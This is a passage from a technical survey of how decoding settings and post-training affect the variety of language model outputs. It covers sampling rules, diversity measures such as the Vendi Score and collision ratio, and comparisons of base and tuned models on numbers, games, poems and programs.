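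Newer figures fit both accounts. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) includes a creative-writing comparison on two models. At very high temperature, top-p's win rate fell to 0.0% for one model and 0.4% for the other, while min-p's stayed at 51.6% and 46.6%. At the lower temperature, each rule led on one model. So min-p protects text quality at extreme temperatures, but nobody has shown that it produces better text than top-p at ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues have kept their broader claims in the revised paper.

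### More probable, but more correct?

Greedy decoding does far less damage to a recent model on a task with a definite answer than it did to GPT-2 and the translation systems of 2019 and 2020. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

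However, the mode is still not a reliable guide to the right answer. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Across different questions, a more probable reply was usually more likely to be right, because models tend to give higher probabilities to their answers on questions they can handle. But among 32 replies to the same question, probability was almost unrelated to correctness, except on the mathematics set. Changing a method's settings to get more probable text raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it, and no method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25.

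A decoding rule can only choose among replies to the same question, so those are the replies to compare. Probability may help a user decide which questions to trust the model with, but it may still be a poor way to choose among replies to one question.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

A low temperature sharpens the distribution over one token at a time. One can instead sharpen the distribution over whole texts by raising each complete text's probability to a power α and rescaling once over all texts. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods are not equivalent.

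The difference lies in what follows each token. A temperature of 1/α gives a token a a weight of P(a)^α. Sharpening whole texts gives it the weight

P(a)^α × the sum of P(continuation | a)^α over all continuations

The extra factor is large when a few continuations take most of the probability and small when many share it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives this result in general form. In the two-token example, plain sampling opens with B 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 lowers that to 31%, because A is the more probable first token. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts is nominally the same amount of sharpening, but it raises the figure to 59%, because B leads to the one text that is much more probable than the others.

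Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two of them. The program writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old text x with the new text y with a probability of

the smaller of 1 and [P(y)^α × Q(x | y)] ÷ [P(x)^α × Q(y | x)]

Here Q(y | x) is the chance of proposing y when the current text is x. After enough rewrites, the surviving text is close to a draw from the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du set α to 4, worked in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten rewrites per block. For replies of average length, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster.

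The table shows the percentage of mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval) problems solved. The last column shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Unsharpened | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
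| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Without additional training, whole-text sharpening came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and surpassed it in programming. But low temperature alone, another form of sharpening, produced most of the gain on MATH500 (19 of the 25 points for the first model and 13 of the 21 for the second). The largest gain that Karan and Du report, 52 points on HumanEval, is not evidence about base models because it came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already gone through post-training.

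Zhang and colleagues retested the method on three newer base models. It scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on MATH-500 than sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of replies that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Such loops are rarer than when Holtzman and colleagues described them, but sharpening still makes them more likely.

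Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues recovered 90% of that gain by generating text with the base model and substituting the trained model's top token only where the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. Greedy decoding of the base model would never choose the substituted tokens. In this case, at least, training achieved something that searching for the base model's most probable text could not.

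Sharpening can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three different texts, each with a probability of 0.2, and a wrong answer by a single text with a probability of 0.4. A plain sample is right 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities gives each right text a weight of 0.04 and the wrong one 0.16, so a sample is now right only 43% of the time. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related effect in majority votes over several replies. Sharpening lowered the accuracy of the vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. It did so even where it made single replies more accurate, because on some problems the leading wrong answer gained more probability than the right one.

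The same arithmetic applies to opinions. If most writers hold a view but each words it differently, while a minority repeats one stock sentence, the most probable text may be the minority's sentence. The mode over texts can therefore differ from the mode over views, so a model that searches for the most probable text may not output the majority view.

### Why a higher temperature restores little variety

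Lowering the temperature removes variety, but raising it mostly doesn't bring variety back when a tuned model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

A temperature of T raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T. If the top token is 9,999 times as probable as the next, a temperature of 2 still leaves it about 100 times as probable, and a temperature of 3 about 22 times. Temperature cannot reorder the answers or recover proportions that training has removed. In the number question, no temperature can turn a tuned model's 98%, 1% and 1% back into 45%, 40% and 15%, because the last two answers have equal probabilities and remain equal at any temperature.

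With a real vocabulary, a high temperature also shifts probability to very unlikely tokens, as an example from Nguyen and colleagues shows. After a sentence about a rainbow that ends with "dispersion of", the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At a temperature of 3, "light" fell to 34.4%, but "sunlight" rose only to 8.1%. The combined probability of all tokens below the top six rose from about 0.1% to 46%, so almost half the draws would have come from them. A min-p of 0.1 removed every token except "light", at 81%, and "sunlight", at 19%, which differ in wording but hardly in content. The same temperature also applies to every other token in the reply, including those where only one continuation makes sense.

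If training has only sharpened a model's distribution, a higher temperature can reverse the change, at least when the answer is a single token. Typicality bias, the tendency of human judges to prefer familiar-sounding text, acts on a model rather like a lower temperature. But if training has also changed which answers are more probable than others, adjusting the temperature can't restore the original order. Asking for several answers in one prompt avoids the tail of improbable tokens, because it changes the text that the model continues instead of flattening every choice.

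### Who controls the settings

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any of these rules, and common software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM includes min-p. Users of Anthropic's models have lost most of that choice. In 2025, Anthropic let developers set either the temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. For current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. The models also reject prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the reply and the model continues it.

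Outsiders cannot switch Claude Fable 5.2 to plain sampling or raise its temperature to see how concentrated its probabilities are. They can still count how often it gives each reply, but the counts depend on both the model and Anthropic's decoding rule.

Software between the user and the model can hide the restriction. Claude Opus 4.7 does not accept the three settings either, but OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, silently ignores them for that model. A researcher who varied the temperature through OpenRouter would get equally repetitive replies at 0.2 and at 1.0, and could easily conclude that post-training had narrowed the model's range of replies when the setting had simply not been applied.

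## How is variety measured, and against what standard?

To show that a model's replies have become less varied, researchers must measure their variety and compare it with a baseline. They use several measures, and variety can rise on one while falling on another.

### Counting answers

When a question has a short list of possible answers, the usual measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is the average penalty of a model that predicts the proportions exactly, which we calculated earlier as 1.01 for the number question. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of answers, the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Proportions of 45%, 40% and 15% give 2.75 effective answers, while 98%, 1% and 1% give 1.12.

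Other effective numbers give rare answers more or less weight. A plain count of the different answers gives an answer from one person the same weight as an answer from half of all people. The collision probability is the chance that two independent replies match. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities, so it depends mostly on the common answers, and 1 divided by it is another effective number. Suppose one answer has a probability of 91% and nine others have 1% each, and training replaces them with two answers at 50% each. The count falls from 10 to 2, but the effective number rises from 1.65 to 2 when calculated from entropy, and from 1.21 to 2 when calculated from the collision probability.

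In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) found the same disagreement between measures in real text. After nine rounds of training on its own output at a temperature of 1, GPT-2 used 24% fewer different words in 13,000 words of text. But the effective number of words, measured by collisions, rose by nearly 90% because the most common words had become less dominant. Srivastava recommends reporting several of these measures together, along with the length of the text and a separate measure of quality.

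None of these counts work for long replies, which almost never match word for word, even when they make the same point. To measure their variety, a researcher has to break them into smaller pieces, group them, or score how similar they are.

### Wording and meaning

A common measure of variety in wording, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies by the total number of such sequences. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show that it can give similar scores to replies that vary in meaning and replies that don't. They asked people to write several replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another says the same thing five times, with replies such as "Not much", "It was pretty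 dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". All 20 word pairs in the first set are different, so its distinct-2 is 1.00. The second set has 14 different pairs out of 15, which gives 0.93.

Word-based measures can also be unreliable when the text is bad. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that their accuracy on low-quality sentences fell below 40% in some cases, and concluded that anyone assessing variety should also assess quality.

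To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each reply into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two lists is typically close to 1 for paraphrases and near 0 for unrelated texts. The most common measure of variety is the average distance (1 minus the similarity) over all pairs of replies.

Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a word-based diversity score for stories written to the same prompt rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for a fully trained reasoning model. The average embedding distance between the stories, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who used only the word-based score would have concluded that post-training had increased variety.

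Another way to measure variety is to test whether replies contradict each other. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used a model that classifies one sentence as contradicting another, following from it, or neither. Each pair of replies adds 1 to the set's score if they contradict each other, subtracts 1 if one follows from the other, and adds nothing otherwise. A refined version weights each classification by the model's confidence.

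The table gives rank correlations for two tests devised by Tevet and Berant. A correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the sets of replies perfectly, and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the right one. In one test, a model wrote the replies at different temperatures. In the other, people wrote the replies, varying the words in every set but the meaning in only some.

| Measure | Temperature | Variety of meaning |
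|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradictions, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Distinct-n correlates strongly with temperature but only weakly with variety in meaning. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mainly changes the form of a text, which is another reason to doubt that raising the temperature restores lost views.

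The contradiction score measures variety in meaning about as well as human raters do, but it suits opinions and claims better than stories. A story about a shipwreck and a story about a wedding don't contradict each other, so the pair adds nothing to the score. On contested questions, contradictory replies may reflect several viewpoints or just an inconsistent model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* could not distinguish between the two. It also warns that a model can lose particular viewpoints and still have a wide statistical spread.

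### From average distance to the Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If replies fall into k equally common and entirely unrelated groups, the average distance in a large sample is about 1 − 1/k. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

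Their alternative starts with a table K of the similarities between all n replies, with 1 for each reply's similarity to itself. The program divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the whole set that lies along one independent direction of difference. The score applies the entropy formula to these shares:

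Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all n replies are the same and n when no two have anything in common. For two replies with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

The Vendi Score and average distance can differ greatly as measures of variety. Suppose 16 replies fall into two unrelated groups of eight, and the replies within each group are identical. Their average distance is 0.53 and their Vendi Score is 2. If instead every pair of replies has a similarity of 0.5, the average distance is slightly lower, at 0.50, but the Vendi Score is 7.1.

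The score depends on which similarity measure the researcher chooses, and it doesn't measure quality. The score also can't exceed the number of replies, so scores from 16 and from 50 replies are not directly comparable. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how sensitive they are to rare items. For measuring variety, the paper recommends a version that gives rare items more weight, and for detecting duplicates, one dominated by the most common items.

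Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to only one of these changes. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Average distance did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi Score, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. However, average distance did better with some embedding models than with others, and collections of 10,000 sentences are very different from 16 replies to one prompt. The result is a reason to check findings based on average distance with another measure, but not to discard them.

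### Within prompts, across prompts and across models

Any of these measures can be applied to repeated replies to one prompt, single replies to many prompts, or replies from several models. A system that always gives the same answer to a given question has no variety within a prompt, but its answers to a thousand different questions can vary widely. Stasaski and Hearst note that dialogue researchers traditionally measured variety across a whole test set, which would not reveal this kind of repetition.

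In Srivastava's exact formula for next-token probabilities, the collision probability of the pooled distribution equals the average collision probability within contexts minus the variation between contexts. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.1, on 200 passages from books, the formula gave 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The model had little more than one effective choice in a typical context, but about 50 across all contexts.

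Pooling models raises the same issue. If two models each repeat a different answer, neither has any variety, but a user who consults both gets two answers. If both models instead give the same two answers, each half the time, the second model adds no new answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured variety within and between models by drawing 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Within a model, the average similarity of replies to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

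### Compared with what?

Two replies to one prompt can reach a similarity of 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and often a format. Randomly paired replies to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2 in the same study, but the revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that these pairs are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this fairer comparison still shows some repetition.

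The two groups also disagree about replies to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a two-dimensional plot, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 new replies from 15 other models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, many other images appeared less often, and the effective number of images was 6.23. Much of that number came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among replies with a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, although the river accounted for 85% of them. Since 1.86 by itself might suggest two roughly equal images, an effective number is easier to interpret alongside the share of the top answer.

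Neither study collected human replies to the same prompts. People might also choose the river most of the time, and without their answers nobody can say how much of the repetition is excessive. Comparing an assistant with its base model shows only how much post-training changed the variety, and the base model may be too narrow or too varied.

Sometimes the task supplies the standard. Renda and colleagues asked models for evenly spread random numbers, so they could compute the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the correct one. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For 98%, 1% and 1% against 45%, 40% and 15%, the distance is 0.53.

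### The collision ratio

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of whatever population it should imitate. They write C for the collision probability and define

R = C(model) ÷ C(target)

An R of 1 means the model is as varied as the target. When R is above 1, the model repeats itself too much, and when R is below 1, it is too varied. Suppose people choose equally among four answers, so C is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, its C is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and R is 0.52 ÷ 0.25 = 2.08. The model has 1.92 effective answers, compared with four for the people.

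For long texts, Skobelev and colleagues measure the average similarity of two independent replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the chance that the two match.

A common view is that language models are inherently too narrow. To test this for SFT, Skobelev and colleagues consider many training runs on different samples of the same target data. Write p for the target probabilities, q for those of one trained model, and b for the bias, meaning the average of q over all the runs minus p. Expanding the squares gives

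average of C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢ bᵢ

The variance, summed over all the answers, can't be negative, so differences between runs make the models more repetitive on average. If the target is a 50/50 split between two answers, and half the runs produce 60/40 while the other half produce 40/60, the average over runs matches the target. But every model has a C of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

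The squared bias can't be negative either. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call the alignment term, can have either sign. It is positive when the model exaggerates answers that are already common and negative when it gives them too little probability. In the four-answer example, the target is even, so this term is zero and the whole gap of 0.27 is squared bias. If the two distributions are swapped, so that people give the four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and every run produces an even split, the squared bias is still 0.27 but the alignment term is −0.54. The gap is then −0.27 and R is 0.48, which means the model is too varied.

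Skobelev and colleagues measured all three terms by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random settings were too varied when trained on the least data and too repetitive at most larger amounts. In models that started with a preference for common tokens, the alignment term was positive only at intermediate amounts of data, where it explained at most 31% of the gap. The starting point therefore influenced the errors but did not determine whether a model was too varied or too repetitive.

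### A limit on the gap

Log loss also limits how wrong a model's variety can be. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence, the model's excess average penalty. The proof treats a pair of independent replies as a single draw. The chance that a pair matches can't differ between two distributions over pairs by more than their total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Since two independent replies have twice the KL divergence of one, the half and the two cancel.

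In the four-answer example, the KL divergence is 0.43, so the gap can be at most 0.66. The actual gap is 0.27. If more training on the target reduced the divergence to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.1. A model that comes close enough to the minimum log loss must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety.

The limit is of little use for long replies, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. With an excess penalty of 0.01 per token, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 2. This gives a limit of 1.41, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

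### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether more human data brings R to 1 in practice. They used four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. In the survey experiment, each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, education and place, and asked for one of the listed answers. The researchers measured the probability of each answer and compared the model's C with how often pairs of real respondents in the same group gave the same answer. The table gives the median R before any further training.

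| Model | US General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models were clearly too narrow on every survey. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on respondents' answers. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median R stayed within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on only a few examples could move R further from 1. For Qwen3.5-2B, R started near 1 and rose as high as 2.22 on the General Social Survey before coming back down.

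A model with an R near 1 can still match human answers poorly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had about the right amount of variety but put much of its probability on the wrong answers. The median total variation distance between model and human answers was at least 0.318 for every model and survey. After training on all the data, it was between 0.057 and 0.109, so training had corrected much more than the amount of variety.

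The improvement also held for respondents whose answers the models had not seen. But the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would produce the right amount of variety on new questions.

For programs, the researchers compared 32 solutions per problem from each model with human-written Python programs that had passed the problem's tests. They represented each program as a tree of its parts and based similarity on the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. On problems that could be scored both before and after fine-tuning, the median R changed as follows.

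| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |

All four moved towards 1, two from above and two from below. The starting values are less reliable for comparing models, because the models ran with different default settings and the analysis left out any output that was not valid Python. Only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's programs were valid before fine-tuning. The human programs were all correct, whereas the models' only had to be valid, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from their mistakes.

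All the results depend on the chosen similarity measure, and the largest model tested has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. The theory for SFT assumes that training aims to match the target, but preference tuning does not have that aim. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly preference-tuned model could differ from the human target in variety, and more data of the same kind would not remove that difference.

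## How much narrower are tuned models than base models?

The most direct way to test for narrowing is to give a base model and its tuned versions the same task and compare their replies. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment that trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. The summaries varied less in both wording and meaning after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Later comparisons cover numbers, games, poems, stories and programs. In most of them, tuned models repeat themselves more, but researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they treat failed replies differently.

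### Random numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct and three models from the Tülu 3 family (one trained with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, and the full version with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers.

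The tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to an even spread, though 7 was still the most common. The χ² statistic, which measures how far the counts are from even, was roughly ten or more times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. People also tend to say 7 when they try to name a random number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a tendency that the base model had already learned from human text. Every 70B model, including the base model, gave less even answers than its 8B counterpart.

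West and Potts also checked whether the base models did better only because their probabilities were more spread out in general. They raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models, up to 3, until their next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

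When the models wrote lists of ten numbers, the counts became more even, and three of the four tuned 70B models came closer to an even spread than the base model did. But the tuned models repeated numbers within a list less often than random draws would, which pooled counts don't show. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about 0.15% of such lists contain none. Three repeats was the most common result for both base models, while no repeats was the most common result for every tuned model. People also repeat too rarely when they try to look random.

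### Games against an opponent who can predict

West and Potts tested models in games where a predictable player loses. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and played the move that beats the model's most likely one. In a version of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place each round and the program searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even at rock-paper-scissors and win six of every seven rounds of hide-and-seek.

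The table gives net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
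| Tülu, full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

In the hide-and-seek game, the program always searches the model's most likely hiding place, so the share of rounds the model loses is roughly the average probability that it picks that place. At 70B, this was about 25% for the base model and 69% for Llama-Instruct, compared with 14% for a random player.

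In rock-paper-scissors, the base models gave their most likely move a probability of about 50% in a typical round. The tuned models were far more predictable in some rounds, and the 70B Llama-Instruct at times gave one move a probability close to 100%. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. This pattern is common in people, but the base models did not consistently show it.

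These differences are large, but they come from one family of base models, and the base models sometimes got slightly different wording because they don't reliably follow instructions. The opponent is also a worst case because it can read the model's probabilities. An opponent that had to learn the model's habits from its past moves would win less often.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, they took five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model, and ran separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Human judges made 60 pairwise comparisons in each contest.

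| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally likely to win, the base model would win all four originality contests only about 1% of the time. Still, each poem appeared in just eight comparisons on average, and there were only four topics. The contests also measure how original the best poem is, not how much a model's poems vary. The printed poems are better evidence of that variation. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep start with "Softly", while the base model's five start with five different words.

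People's preferences among the poems were almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and modestly related to pleasantness (0.34). The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. A developer who tuned a model on such preferences would therefore reward pleasant poems and give originality almost no weight.

### Comparison with groups of people

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares answers from ten 7B models with human answers from two earlier psychology experiments.

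In the first experiment, people twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. Two picks by the same person tended to be closer together than picks by different people, so people differ in fairly stable ways. Murthy and colleagues measured the gap between these two kinds of variation as 15.82 for the human group. They then simulated 150 people with each model, for instance by starting the prompt with a person's race, gender, home town, age and job.

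No model came near 15.82. Preference tuning lowered the score by about half a point on average, a drop that is statistically clear but very small compared with the gap between models and people. So models without preference tuning already had most of the shortfall.

This is partly because of how sampling works. If the prompt doesn't describe a specific person, all 150 simulated people are the same model with the same prompt, so two answers from one simulated person differ as much, on average, as answers from two different ones. Even a model that exactly reproduced the overall spread of people's colour answers would not simulate distinct individuals unless something in the text set them apart. Descriptions of people could have done this, but they didn't bring any model close to the human score.

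In the second experiment, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the pattern of answers, a statistical model estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by about 0.08 on average, and only a few models reached the human level, none of them preference-tuned. Unlike people, the models generally did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

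This evidence is mostly about preference tuning, not the full change from base model to assistant. In four of the five pairs, the comparison model had already been instruction-tuned. The fifth used a raw Llama 2 base model, but Murthy and colleagues excluded it from the results because too many of its answers were invalid.

### Similar replies from different models

The comparisons so far use small, artificial tasks. Jiang and colleagues took their 100 open-ended prompts from a collection of about 26,000 real requests to chatbots. Besides the high similarity scores already described, they found different models using the same wording. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models, made by the same company, both gave "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, shared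 several phrases in their advertisements for a phone case.

To measure this overlap, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 replies to each prompt and selected the 50 most alike. These came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If every model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote a reply, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between one and 22, so the models overlap considerably but remain partly distinguishable.

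Jiang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. They mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes. They sampled with a top-p of 0.9, but mode-seeking decoding can't explain most of the repetition, since 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 with min-p at a temperature of 2.

The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. Replies from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805. In Jiang and colleagues' data, replies to the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the metaphors were only about 0.1 more similar than that. Metaphors for time, the topic of the best-known example, were among the least varied.

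### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for repetition across many requests instead of within one in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a request for every combination. Sixteen tuned open-weight models then answered the requests, producing about 1.13 million poems, roughly 70,000 per model.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. The topics ranged from romance to incarceration, so the requests don't explain this. Other words and phrases were characteristic of particular models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about incarceration,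 two models began almost identically, Olmo 3.1 32B with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 3B with "Cold steel walls confine".

Matthews and Hamilton also measured how much of each model's writing came from its most common words and rhymes. They counted each word or rhyming pair once per poem and compared the models' poems with 1,442 published poems by humans.

| Share of all uses taken by the most common 1% | Tuned models | Human poems |
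|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46.3% to 61.5% | 24.9% |
| Rhyming pairs | 30.7% to 49.8% | 11.9% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A larger collection contains more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary includes more words and covers more of the text. If each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the top 1% covers 53% of the uses in a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 60% in a vocabulary of 50,000. An effect of about seven points would reduce the gap in the table but not close it. The human poems are also the work of many published poets, and a single poet with 70,000 poems would have favourite words too. The two collections also differ in their mix of forms and topics.

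The models also used rare words and rhymes, but not often. Even counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, and larger models rhymed more. A reader who saw twenty poems would probably conclude that the model knew only a few stock rhymes. It takes a much larger sample to learn what a model can write, rather than what it usually writes.

All 16 models had been through post-training, and each ran with its default sampling settings. The poems therefore show how concentrated the writing of current tuned models is, but not whether post-training, decoding or the original text caused this.

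### Counting only usable replies

Shypula and colleagues argue that varied replies are of little use if they are bad, since random tokens are extremely varied. They measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts only replies that are both good and different from each other.

For programs, they could do this without a human or AI judge. They wrote 108 prompts that specified a program's input but left open what it should do, and drew 32 programs per prompt from each model. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the tests. For 100 creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

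The table gives the difference between tuned and base models as an effect size, which is the gap in average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Positive values mean the tuned models were more varied, and values above 0.8 or below −0.8 count as large.

| Tuned with | Programs, ignoring quality | Programs, effective diversity | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, effective diversity |
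|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.42 | 1.36 | −2.61 | 1.66 |
| DPO | −2.37 | 1.10 | −4.27 | 0.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.12 | 1.54 | −5.68 | 3.91 |

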